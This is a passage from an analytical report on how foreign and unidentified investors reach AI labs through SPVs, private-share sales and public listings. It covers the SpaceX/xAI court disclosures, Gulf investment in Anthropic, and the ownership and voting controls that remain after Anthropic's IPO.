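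The SEC's counting rule normally treats a company or partnership on the share ledger as one holder, however many people have invested in it. Suppose a lab has 1,500 countable record holders, of which 30 are SPVs with 100 investors each. If the SEC counted the investors instead of the SPVs, the total would be 1,470 plus 3,000, or 4,470, and the lab would have to register. Ripple faced the same counting problem in the Linqto bankruptcy.

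As an exception, a company must count the beneficial owners behind a vehicle if it knows, or has reason to know, that people are using the vehicle primarily to get around section 12(g). It is hard to prove that this is the primary purpose, because most SPVs have another obvious one, such as letting people invest who could never meet a lab's minimum. An SPV that a company helped set up just as it approached 2,000 holders would look much more like evasion.

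Because the exception depends on what the company knows, it may discourage a lab from asking questions. Collecting the names of everyone in its SPVs would help a lab understand its ownership, but would also make it harder to claim that it didn't know if one of them was being used to avoid the limit. The phrase "reason to know" is meant to cover companies that deliberately avoid finding out. Banning SPVs avoids the problem, which gives a private company a modest reason to do so, though nothing suggests that this was why Anthropic banned them.

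### What CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review a foreign investment that gives the investor control of a US business. In businesses with sensitive technology it can also review smaller stakes, but only if the foreign investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions. Carl gets none of these through Birch, so his stake would usually fall outside review even if CFIUS knew about it. A separate provision exempts passive foreign investors in US-managed funds. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective argued that, on paper, this would let a hostile government supply all of a fund's money without review, provided it had no say in decisions and no special access to information. CFIUS can question the parties to a deal that nobody filed, but it first has to learn of the deal from the press, an informant, another agency or its own searches. It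 reviewed 337 separate transactions in 2022, and it is unlikely to notice a $100,000 interest in a Delaware LLC unless somebody already suspects the buyer.

### How many owners go unidentified?

No official count of unidentified owners in SPVs seems to exist. The closest measurement covers large liquidity funds, which resemble money market funds and which institutions mostly use to hold cash. In the third quarter of 2025, "unknown" investors outside the United States held $104 billion of the roughly $415 billion in these funds, according to SEC figures published by Crane Data. Advisers use that category on Form PF for foreign investors whose type they can't reasonably find out because the investors go through intermediaries.

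A quarter is a large share, especially since these are big advisers with compliance departments. But the figure can't be assumed to apply to SPVs, because institutions often put cash into liquidity funds through banks and online platforms, while an SPV sponsor usually signs up each investor directly. Final investors might be harder to identify in an SPV with several layers and an offshore feeder than in a liquidity fund, but they would probably be much easier to identify in an SPV with ten local investors.

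The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's figures cover far more funds, but they measure foreign ownership instead. The group analysed Form ADV data on 56,134 private funds that active advisers managed at the end of 2023, with about $21 trillion in assets. Half of the funds had at least some foreign ownership, and foreign investors owned about $8.4 trillion, or 40% of the assets. The group also found 4,960 funds, with $1.7 trillion in assets, that had no more than three beneficial owners and were at least half foreign-owned.

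The group concluded that foreign individuals control those 4,960 funds "by definition", but this does not follow. One of the three owners may be a Canadian pension fund or a feeder fund with hundreds of investors, and a limited partner normally leaves decisions to the manager. The analysis does show how much foreign money is in funds whose public filings give numbers but no names. It does not show that the owners were unidentified, since the advisers may have known exactly who they were.

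By the group's account, FinCEN used bank reports to identify more than 20 US fund advisers with significant ties to Russian oligarchs or Russian-linked illicit activity, and more than 60 others that had managed funds with oligarchs' money in them. According to 2022 press reports, some advisers did not know who ultimately owned the money they managed, and new sanctions on Russia caught them off guard. These cases prove that the problem is real, but they include only investors who were identified, so they don't show how many others there were.

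### The case against wider disclosure

The main argument for ending the register was the burden it put on ordinary businesses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the exemption would relieve millions of law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security". The argument is strong for a plumber who has to learn a new federal form and risks a penalty for forgetting to file it, but weaker for an SPV, whose administrator has usually already collected the investors' names and identity documents.

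FinCEN gave similar reasons for postponing the adviser rule. It wanted to fit the rule to different kinds of advisers and reduce their costs, according to American Banker's *Treasury pauses AML rule for investment advisors*. It estimated that the delay would save about $1.5 billion in present value, or $153 million to $183 million a year, according to PolicyRisk's summary. The annual figures seem low because they spread the savings over about 12 years, while the delay lasts two. Over two years the saving is more like $750 million a year, which is still only about $30 for every $1 million in the private funds that report on Form PF. Those funds had $25.5 trillion in assets in early 2025. The burden is heavier for small firms than this average suggests, since a sponsor with a single $5 million vehicle can't spread the cost of a compliance programme across billions of dollars in assets.

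Privacy is a more serious objection. A wealthy family may fear fraudsters or kidnappers, and an investment firm may not want competitors to see what it is buying. A confidential register addresses some of these concerns, but it can leak, and a later government can use the names for purposes nobody mentioned when they were collected. FinCEN's November proposal on bank checks shows how quickly purposes can widen. It would confirm that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it. WilmerHale warned that banks could later face scrutiny over why they asked and over any information they passed on for immigration enforcement.

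Disclosure rules are also less effective when people lie. If Carl's government wants to hide its stake, it can pay a cousin of Carl's with a clean record and a US passport to invest under the cousin's own name. A register would then contain a false entry. Prosecutors could charge the lie as a crime, which would give the cousin a reason to refuse, but someone would first have to discover the arrangement, and neither Birch's paperwork nor the lab's ledger would show any sign of it.

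## Has foreign money reached AI labs without being seen?

Foreign money has reached at least one AI lab without the public knowing at the time. Chinese investors bought into xAI through SPVs while it was private, which became public only through a newspaper investigation. The best records concern SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's finance chief knew that foreign money came in through middlemen, but the public did not. Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken foreign state money openly. Much less is known about who invested in the vehicles that hold their shares.

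### Chinese buyers of Musk's private companies

In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that wealthy Chinese investors were buying stakes in SpaceX, xAI and Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. All three were private, and xAI was still separate from SpaceX. Three asset managers with links to China had sold more than $30 million of these stakes in two years, according to a summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

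The managers used SPVs because US authorities and some companies were wary of Chinese capital. The SPVs also kept the investors' names out of public view, according to Reuters in Deccan Herald's *Chinese investors privately take stakes in Elon Musk's companies*. Democratic senators Warren and Kim (2026) described the layers in a letter to the Pentagon. As with Carl's feeder, an offshore entity put the money into a US fund, this one run by a western private equity firm.

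The sums were tiny for such large companies. An estimate of Musk's stake by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica implies that SpaceX was worth roughly $350 billion at the time, so $30 million would have bought about 0.01% of it. The total covers all three companies, and xAI's part could be a few million dollars or most of it.

The Financial Times found that the buyers mainly wanted profit, not technology or influence over policy. Fortune (2025) added that they hoped to gain from Musk's closeness to President Trump. Much of this came from people involved in the deals, who were in a position to know but also had good reason to describe their motives as commercial.

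SpaceX bought xAI in early February 2026, when both were private. Anyone who still held SpaceX shares through a vehicle then also owned a small part of an AI lab, even if they had invested years earlier, when SpaceX made only rockets and satellites.

### The list that came out in court

Iqbaljit Kahlon, a financier who had dealt with SpaceX since about 2007, ran many of the known vehicles. His firm, Tomales Bay Capital, bought SpaceX stock, put it into funds and charged investors fees for a stake in those funds. A failed deal in 2021 led to a Delaware lawsuit between Kahlon and another investor, and Kahlon and SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, had to testify.

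ProPublica went to court to unseal the records. SpaceX opposed the request, and Tomales Bay appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court and lost. Tomales Bay's investor list became public in June 2026, the month SpaceX listed its shares. ProPublica reported that the list added hundreds of names to SpaceX's known owners. At least a dozen investors had addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia. They invested between $800,000 and $40 million each from 2018 to 2021. At SpaceX's 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion, $40 million was about 0.12% of the company.

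Four entries on the list stand out:

| Investor | Amount | When | What is known about the money | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An entity owned by David Su, co-founder of the Beijing venture firm MPCi | $15 million | 2020 | MPCi has backed Chinese competitors of SpaceX and worked with Chinese government funds | MPCi said Su received no non-public information |
| Funds affiliated with Bracket Capital | About $48 million | 2017–2020 | Bracket has money from Qatar's royal family, according to an email from Kahlon | None |
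| AM FIG Cayman Limited | About $10 million | 2020 | The list gives an address in Doha, Qatar | None reported |
| HAL9001 Partners Fund I, a Delaware LLC | About $10 million | 2020 | Unknown; the venture capitalist Roman Sobachevskiy signed its founding documents | Sobachevskiy did not respond |

Some of the Tomales Bay funds may have held other companies too, so not every dollar necessarily went into SpaceX.

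Su is the businessman with ties to Chinese military contractors. The US government sanctioned two satellite companies his firm had backed, for allegedly helping the Russian mercenary group Wagner. One of them, Spacety, has denied supporting Wagner. In May 2026 the government sanctioned one of the two companies again, for allegedly helping Iran attack US forces. ProPublica found no evidence that Su himself did anything improper. MPCi said he was a Singapore citizen who lived there and was responsible for the firm's dollar funds, though a 2024 profile said he had spent nearly all of the previous 20 years in China.

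Tomales Bay's lawyer, Ryan Stonerock, replied that most of the listed investors, and perhaps all, were not citizens of Russia, China or any other adversary. He said that none was an agent of such a country and that some merely had mailing addresses there. He may well be right about citizenship, but a citizenship check can miss ties to a foreign state. Su could easily pass one, although his firm has worked with Chinese state funds.

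The records show that Bracket had Qatari royal money, but not that it used that money for SpaceX.

In the case of the Delaware company HAL9001, even the sponsor's own list does not show who put up the $10 million. The Treasury recently imposed a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars on a company that Sobachevskiy co-owned, for managing a different investment for a sanctioned Russian oligarch. A Tomales Bay spokesperson said the oligarch had no involvement in the SpaceX investment, and nobody has accused Sobachevskiy personally of wrongdoing.

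### What SpaceX knew

Kahlon testified that SpaceX preferred to avoid Chinese investors because it was a defence contractor, but found them "acceptable" if they came through offshore vehicles. These investors typically used entities in the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands or Hong Kong. His lawyers wrote in a filing that he had helped Chinese investors buy in this way on "a number of occasions".

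Testimony from Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, partly supports Kahlon. Johnsen said the company had no formal policy, only "preferences that kind of feel like a policy", and that he asked fund managers to avoid Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean owners. He had discussed Chinese ownership with Kahlon and trusted him to bring in only investors the company approved of. In the public part of the deposition, nobody asked Johnsen whether routing Chinese money offshore made it acceptable, so that claim rests mainly on Kahlon, who was a party to the lawsuit.

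SpaceX also had specific information about some foreign investors. Kahlon told Johnsen by email about the Qatari royal money in one fund. Kahlon also testified that some Chinese investors were "directly on the cap table", ProPublica reported in October 2025. If so, SpaceX had their names in its own records. In his testimony, he did not identify them or say how much they owned. SpaceX did not answer ProPublica's questions.

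ProPublica asked 13 lawyers and other experts about the offshore arrangement. Twelve had never heard of a US company with such a requirement and could think of no purpose except hiding Chinese ownership. The thirteenth had heard of companies using it for that purpose. Foreign investors often choose Cayman vehicles for tax reasons, but that does not explain why the company selling the stake would prefer them. SpaceX may have wanted to hide large holdings from regulators, or just to keep legal investments out of the news.

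The failed 2021 deal fits the second explanation better. Kahlon had the chance to buy more than $500 million of SpaceX stock from a Florida private equity firm, and he raised $50 million of the price from Leo Group, a Shanghai company. A Leo executive later testified that on their first call, Leo was told it would be best not to disclose SpaceX's name. Leo then named SpaceX in a regulatory filing, and the Chinese business press reported it.

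SpaceX had Leo's purchase cancelled. It let Kahlon buy only part of the Florida firm's stake and bought much of the rest itself. Johnsen testified that the coverage was "not helpful for our company as a government contractor". Kahlon said he had intended to tell Johnsen about Leo and expected him to approve.

SpaceX had strong control over share transfers and used it to stop a half-billion-dollar sale between two outsiders. But if Kahlon's account is right, the sale would have gone through had Leo kept quiet. SpaceX also continued to let Kahlon's firm buy large amounts of stock.

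How much the government knows is harder to establish. In February 2026, Warren and Kim asked the Pentagon how many SpaceX shares investors with ties to China held, and whether it had known about them before the press reports. They wrote that no public figure existed and that nothing indicated whether these investors had gained any influence over the company. The Pentagon also needs this information itself, because it must check whether foreign owners of its contractors could gain access to classified work.

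Even very large state investors could stay out of public view while SpaceX was private. Several sovereign funds' holdings became public only in August 2026, in quarterly reports that the company's listing had made compulsory, according to Caixin's *主权基金集中现身SpaceX股东名单 持仓规模首次曝光* (2026).

### Abu Dhabi buys Anthropic shares from FTX

The largest known foreign purchase of existing Anthropic shares took place through a public bankruptcy case. FTX and its trading firm Alameda paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic in 2021. In March 2024, FTX, by then bankrupt, agreed to sell about two-thirds of that stake for $884 million. CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024) drew on court filings that named the buyers.

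ATIC Third International Investment Company agreed to buy 16,664,167 shares for $500 million, or $30 each. CoinDesk reported that Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, owned all of the company. Other buyers included the trading firm Jane Street, the venture fund HOF Capital, the Ford Foundation and funds managed by Fidelity, according to BTW Media.

Abu Dhabi therefore bought 57% of the shares FTX sold, or about 3% of Anthropic if the 8% figure was still accurate. The shares carried no votes. Later funding rounds will have reduced that percentage, but even if they halved it, a buyer who kept the shares would have held about $14 billion of stock at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.

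Anthropic had some say over who could buy FTX's stake. Its founders Dario and Daniela Amodei had the right to challenge potential investors but took no part in the sale talks, according to CNBC reporting cited in PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*. The company ruled out Saudi money, and its executives cited national security, according to a CNBC report quoted by The Block. CoinDesk reported that it had not ruled out other sovereign funds, including Mubadala. The reporting on the Saudi exclusion relied on unnamed sources, but the list of buyers was public, so anyone could check who the direct buyers were.

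That is less help with indirect buyers, such as the family offices that bought into some of the smaller vehicles.

### Gulf money that the labs announced

In July 2025, Dario Amodei wrote to staff that Anthropic itself would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, even though this would enrich "dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He wanted the investments to be purely financial and to give the investors no leverage over the company.

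The Qatar Investment Authority, a state fund, then joined Anthropic's rounds of September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, according to Zawya. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reported that MGX, the Abu Dhabi state-backed company that also bought OpenAI stock, co-led the February round. MGX had been discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). An investment below $1 billion would have bought less than 0.3% of the company at that round's valuation.

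Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that MGX owned stakes in all three labs by June 2026. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. The Qatari fund and HUMAIN, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's state fund, had also invested in xAI. Semafor wrote that Anthropic had at first refused the region's money and then changed its mind. The FTX sale suggests the refusal was narrower than that, since Anthropic had not ruled out Mubadala as a buyer in 2024.

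Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, criticised Anthropic for publishing a policy paper that warned against authoritarian governments without mentioning that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company, a holding he called "seldom publicly acknowledged". The charge of inconsistency is serious, and Amodei had conceded much of it in his message. But the holding was not secret. The May 2026 announcement on the website of GIC (2026), a Singapore state fund, lists Abu Dhabi's MGX among the round's significant investors, along with GIC itself and Temasek, another Singapore state investor.

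A lab must know who an investor is before it can set conditions, such as no board seat and limited reports, or decline the investor's money next time.

### OpenAI and the limits of the evidence

OpenAI barred Chinese investors from its private fundraising rounds, according to one unnamed person cited in The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms, including SpaceX* (2026). The report does not date the ban or define "Chinese investor". The term might mean a citizen, a resident, a company based in China, or a fund with any Chinese money, and Su would fit only some of these definitions. Even a strict ban on new rounds would not cover resales of existing shares, for which OpenAI has to rely on its consent rule.

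Partners at Chinese venture firms, including Source Code Capital and ZhenFund, quietly bought minority stakes in American AI start-ups. The Information found about ten previously unreported deals, and it named the video firm HeyGen and the start-up Opus Clip among the China-backed companies. These companies build products with AI and are far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, so the deals show that Chinese investors were interested in American AI, but not that they reached the leading labs.

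The SpaceX names became public because two investors had a dispute, a newsroom paid lawyers, and a court agreed to unseal the file. The shortage of public names at OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that they have no such owners. Layered vehicles sold stakes in Anthropic so widely that the buyers were probably not all American. It is not known how much of the money was foreign or whether any of it came from a hostile state.

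### How a small stake could do harm

The most direct danger is that a foreign investor learns something useful to a competitor. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, an Indiana University professor who has reviewed foreign investments for the State Department, told ProPublica that the key question was whether China-based investors got non-public information about SpaceX's technology or strategy. They might pass it to Chinese competitors. At an AI lab, the equivalent might be how many chips it has ordered, when a new data centre will open, or how far along its next model is.

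In 2021 Kahlon promised Leo quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits to the company and interviews with its chief financial officer. SpaceX cancelled the deal, so the promise doesn't show that Leo received any of this. Stonerock said Tomales Bay's investors got only fund accounts with quarterly valuations. But a sponsor might offer more, as Kahlon did, because access to the company helps to sell the fund.

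An investor might also put pressure on the sponsor. Suppose Birch's manager has dinner with the lab's finance chief every month, and Carl's government offers to put $200 million into the manager's next fund. The manager now has a reason to ask Carl's questions at dinner, or to argue for a partnership in Carl's country. Kahlon seems to have had this kind of standing with SpaceX, since he said he had acted as a "back channel" between the company and foreign regulators. He also needed his investors. In 2021, while raising money for a deal, he joked in a text to a Bracket employee about asking the "big guy" for a bailout, though it is unclear whom or what he meant. ProPublica's reports don't describe him pressing SpaceX for anything on an investor's behalf.

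An investor can profit without any access to the company. SpaceX's valuation rose about 81-fold from 2019 to June 2026. Even if new share issues and fees had halved that gain, $10 million invested at the 2019 price would have become about $400 million. However, the investors in China and Russia whom ProPublica identified seemed to be wealthy businesspeople or their children, not governments. The clearest example of a foreign state profiting from an AI lab is Abu Dhabi, which bought its shares in the name of a company it owns.

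Amodei wrote that an investor's implicit promise to join future rounds could give it "some soft power" and make its wishes harder to resist, as quoted in TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. He is unusually well placed to see the problem, but his warning is not an example of an investor getting its way. It also applies mainly to investors like MGX that invest openly, because a secret investor would have to reveal its identity to threaten to withhold further funding.

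Publicly known investors can also have hidden ties. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, co-founded MGX. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee cited reporting that G42 had tried to obscure its ties to Beijing by moving its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm, after allegedly committing to sell them. The staff report is partisan and also attacks the Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon. But if its account of G42 is right, knowing an investor's name isn't enough to know whose interests it serves.

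The only harm that clearly occurred came from the investments being discovered. SpaceX lost a planned transaction because of Leo's filing, which also led to years of litigation, and Johnsen said the press coverage gave competitors an argument against the company. The later disclosures brought letters from Congress. These harms did not depend on the Chinese investors learning a secret or influencing a decision.

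### Why it may matter very little

An ordinary SPV investor like Carl gets no vote and no information from the lab, and Birch's manager usually has little to pass on. A government that wants a lab's secrets would learn more by recruiting an employee or breaking into the lab's computers than by buying Ana's shares. Much of the information in investor updates also leaks to the press, as Anthropic's finances did before its IPO.

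The sums are also small. In March 2025, ProPublica added up the Chinese investments in SpaceX whose amounts were publicly known, and the total was well under $100 million.

US officials respond that China systematically uses minority stakes to gain leverage and information, and experts told ProPublica that regulators treat even private Chinese investors as potential agents of the state. Officials also often ask companies to add up all their Chinese investment, because twenty stakes that each look harmless may belong to people who answer to the same government. Warren and Kim went further and called the mere possibility of Chinese leverage over SpaceX an unacceptable risk. That standard is too strict to be much use. Under it, a $50,000 fund investment by a retired Singaporean with some tie to China would be the same kind of problem as a Chinese state fund's board seat.

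The risk of leaks and pressure depends much more on what the sponsor knows than on how many layers separate the investor from the lab. A stranger who sells slices of a forward contract on Telegram has no inside information to pass on, so his foreign customers can only make or lose money. Kahlon, by contrast, knew SpaceX's finance chief personally and bought stock with the company's approval. A lab therefore has more to fear from a trusted insider's approved fund than from most of the vehicles it bans.

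## What control over owners is left after a lab goes public, and could it be stronger?

Once a company lists its shares, it no longer chooses who buys them. Investors traded 857 million Anthropic shares on 19 November 2026, the company's first day on the Nasdaq, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Anthropic's board vetted none of the buyers. For up to a year, Anthropic can still decide when most of its earlier holders may sell. Its charter also limits what shareholders can vote on, and those limits will last much longer.

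### From a consent rule to a lock-up

Buyers and sellers on an exchange never learn each other's names, so a board can't approve a buyer in advance. Companies therefore normally drop their consent rules when they list, and Anthropic's can't apply to trades on the Nasdaq.

Ending the rule doesn't validate earlier sales that broke it. If Ana had sold Anthropic shares to Birch without approval in 2025, Anthropic could still refuse to recognise Birch as their owner. But it would have little reason to do so, because Ana could lawfully transfer the same shares to Birch once they were free to trade. A listing therefore works almost like an amnesty for a buyer whose seller is honest, though Anthropic has not announced an actual amnesty. On listing day, its public warning still ruled out SPVs as buyers of its stock, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, a guide on a financial comparison site.

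For now, the consent rule has been replaced by a lock-up, in which existing holders agree not to sell for a set period after the offering. Anthropic's covers about 15.5 billion shares, including those it may have to issue for stock options, stock units and convertible notes (loans that turn into shares). Most holders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell all their shares. The co-founders and certain holders with more than 0.5% of the company must wait up to 365 days. At the $83 offer price, 0.5% was worth about $7.5 billion, so few SPVs are likely to face the longer wait.

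The shares come free in stages, which Bercea took from the final prospectus:

| Date | Shares that become free to trade |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by staff, former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 and 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million each time |
| 19 January and 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million each time |
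| After the 2026 annual results | Up to 1.7 billion, then further batches |
| After the first-quarter 2027 results, or by 17 May 2027 | Up to 3.0 billion, including all that remain in the 180-day group |
| After the third-quarter 2027 results, or by 18 November 2027 | The last shares, including most of the co-founders' |

Anthropic let staff sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026). The 315 million shares released that day were worth about $26 billion at the offer price, more than four times the planned size of the company's tender earlier in the year. Anthropic knew every buyer in that tender, but on the Nasdaq its staff could sell to anyone with a brokerage account. Nobody outside the company yet knows how many staff sold.

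In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* described a plan to let existing shareholders sell in the offering. In the end, only the seven co-founders sold shares in it, for about $2 billion.

### Have SPV investors received their shares?

By early December, no news outlet seems to have reported that an SPV had handed Anthropic shares to its investors or had failed to do so. This is probably because the November release was for staff and other insiders, and an SPV on Anthropic's ledger cannot sell its first shares until 15 December. If it is in the 180-day group, it should be able to sell the rest by 17 May.

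Even then, investors have to wait for the sponsor to pay out, and investors in Cedar, the vehicle that bought half of Birch, have to wait for two sponsors.

Many people who bought into the FTX vehicles second- or third-hand are in this position. Anthropic's policies treat their purchases as void. But once the top vehicle has shares it can sell, Anthropic has no part in dividing the proceeds. Each sponsor owes that money to the investors below under its vehicle's own agreement, even though Anthropic doesn't recognise those investors.

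The listing created a new danger for vehicles that Anthropic never recorded, because it gave dishonest sellers their first easy chance to sell the same shares twice. Suppose Ana still works at Anthropic and secretly sold her 10,000 shares to Birch while the company was private. On 19 November she could sell 1,000 of them again at the opening price of $111.50 and keep the $111,500.

### Shares with very little to vote on

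Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one was for sale to the public.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote a share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
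| N | Mostly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who are supposed to keep the company to its stated public purpose. They elect four of the seven directors and choose their own successors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the founders' single share is enough to win the general vote that elects the other three directors.

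Outside investors had slightly more say before the listing, when holders of voting preferred stock elected one director by themselves (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Now no outside investor can elect a director without the founders' agreement.

Suppose a foreign state buys $10 billion of Class A stock at $83 a share. It would own about 120 million of the 7.73 billion Class A shares and have 0.78% of the general vote. Even if it bought every Class A share, it would have only 49.9%, and the founders could still outvote it. It would do better to try to win over the founders or the trustees, which doesn't require owning stock.

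Sources disagree about how much power the Trust has against the founders. Zinner stresses that the Trust has kept its board majority. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders largely run the company, because together with the employees they can overrule the Trust, which takes over only once enough founders have left. On either view, someone who buys shares on the Nasdaq doesn't get control.

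Class N stock instead lets Anthropic take billions from a partner without giving it votes. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google held 13.4%. Amazon's convertible notes alone entitled it to 1.84 billion shares, worth $152.8 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Seven companies also bought $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the offering. They included NVIDIA, Microsoft and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic chose these investors, much as it did in its private funding rounds.

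The limit on votes generally ends when the partner sells to an unaffiliated buyer, because the Class N shares then become Class A shares. A single investor that bought Amazon's whole stake would get about 10% of the general vote, though Amazon had none. The founders would still have 50.1%.

A listed company can also limit an owner by contract. Amazon agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Its 14.6% stake is above that cap, possibly because the two figures use different share counts. If the count includes every share Anthropic might have to issue, Amazon's stake is about 10.6%. A cap like this works because Amazon is a known partner that could lose its contract, whereas Anthropic has no such contract with someone who buys shares through a broker.

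None of these share classes deals with influence through money. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Suppliers also have rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner cautions that these rights don't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, a partner that can withhold billions of dollars has more influence than a shareholder with 0.78% of the vote.

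### Keeping buyers out of an offering

SpaceX excluded investors in mainland China and Hong Kong from its June 2026 offering, and OpenAI reportedly plans something similar. A company can do this because its banks decide who gets shares at the offer price. They can reject an order from a Shanghai fund or decline to market the shares there. Anthropic made public offerings in the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the UK and parts of Europe, but not in China.

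The exclusion stops working once trading begins. Suppose Carl lives in Hong Kong and wants 1,000 Anthropic shares, but the banks won't sell him any at $83. The next morning, he can buy them through an international broker for $111.50 each, or $28,500 more in total, from a seller who doesn't know who he is. If he waits until 24 November, when the price has fallen below $83, he pays less than the banks would have charged him. Brokers must turn away people on US sanctions lists, but very few people in China are on one.

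A rule based on residence also misses some of the people it seems to be aimed at. David Su, the Beijing venture capitalist on the SpaceX investor list, could pass if he lives in Singapore, as his firm says. The same rule would block an American teacher living in Hong Kong.

The exclusion does have some effect on large investors, because an offering is a rare chance to buy billions of dollars of stock at one fixed price. A state fund that has to build the same stake on the open market will probably push the price up as it buys, and may have to disclose the stake.

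### What the public can see after a listing

US securities law requires anyone who beneficially owns more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares to file a public report. Filers must state their citizenship or, if they are companies, where they were organised. People who act together must count their holdings together. Investors who want influence have five business days to file, while some passive institutions get longer.

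The 5% disclosure threshold is very high for a company as large as Anthropic. It comes to about 387 million Class A shares, or $32 billion at the offer price, so a foreign state could spend $30 billion without reaching it. The rule also doesn't cover non-voting shares such as Class N, although Anthropic disclosed Amazon's and Google's holdings in its prospectus.

Quarterly reports reveal much smaller stakes. Investment managers who control at least $100 million of US-listed stock must publish a list of their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The first reports to cover Anthropic should appear by mid-February 2027. In August, such reports revealed several sovereign funds' SpaceX holdings.

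But these reports list the fund manager, not its clients. If Carl's government gives $2 billion to a London fund manager who buys Anthropic stock, the report shows only the London firm. The government could also sign a total return swap with a bank, which would buy the shares to hedge its risk and report them as its own. Smaller holders who buy through brokers appear in neither kind of report, and the company's ledger shows only the brokers' nominee.

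A secret owner learns less from a stake in a listed lab than from a stake in a private one. A public company generally can't give important news to favoured investors before everyone else unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. The kind of access Kahlon promised Leo would now carry legal risk for the company. A competitor can also read Anthropic's accounts without buying shares.

### What airlines do about foreign votes

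Listed airlines have had to limit foreign ownership for decades. Under US law, an airline counts as American only if US citizens own or control at least 75% of the votes and actually control the company. Its president and at least two-thirds of its directors and managing officers must also be US citizens.

American Airlines stays within the limit through its charter. Foreigners can buy its shares on the exchange, but can vote them only if the company has registered them on a separate foreign stock record. It registers shares in the order it receives requests and stops at the legal limit. Suppose an airline has 100 million votes and foreigners have already registered 24.9 million. A Canadian pension fund that buys 1 million shares can register 100,000. The other 900,000 carry no vote until another foreign holder leaves the record.

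The airline doesn't have to find out who its foreign shareholders are, because foreigners who don't identify themselves have no right to vote. One who votes anyway through an American nominee breaks the rule, but the airline may never notice.

This design would have caught none of the known cases at AI labs or SpaceX. The Anthropic shares that Abu Dhabi bought from FTX had no votes, and Tomales Bay's investors owned interests in funds, not SpaceX shares. The design would add little at Anthropic now, since the founders outvote everyone else. It would be more useful at a lab where each share had an equal vote and no holder had control.

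Limiting foreign investors' votes costs little. The transfer agent keeps one more list, and foreign investors may pay slightly less for shares they might not be able to vote. The bigger objection is that the limit treats a Norwegian pension fund and a Chinese military supplier alike. A lab could restrict only investors from certain countries, but it would then have to decide whether someone like Su counts as being from one of them.

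Some US shipping companies go further, because the law also limits foreign ownership in coastal shipping. Their charters let them withhold dividends on foreign-owned shares above the limit and buy those shares back. This would affect even an owner who only wants the profit. But the company has to know which owners are foreign, and for that it depends on what holders and brokers certify.

### What the Pentagon asks its contractors

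A company needs a security clearance of its own to work with classified information. Before granting one, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, reviews whether foreigners own or could influence the company. The company must disclose any foreign person who owns 5% or more of any class of its shares, directly or indirectly. It must also report foreign directors, large foreign debts and significant foreign income, and keep these disclosures up to date.

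If the agency sees a risk, it can require changes. For a small foreign holder, a board resolution that bars the holder from classified work may be enough. If a foreign company owns the whole business, the agency may insist that US citizens with security clearances vote the owner's shares and that the owner stay out of daily management.

SpaceX already faced these rules as a defence contractor, and they would not have required it to list the Tomales Bay investors individually. The largest investment on the list from an address in China, Hong Kong or Russia was at most about 0.12% of SpaceX, roughly one-fortieth of the 5% threshold.

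Abu Dhabi's purchase from FTX amounted to about 3% of Anthropic, but the 5% test applies to each class of shares separately, so the buyer could well have crossed the threshold for the class it bought. The Pentagon would still have learned nothing new about the buyer from a review, because the bankruptcy court had published its name.

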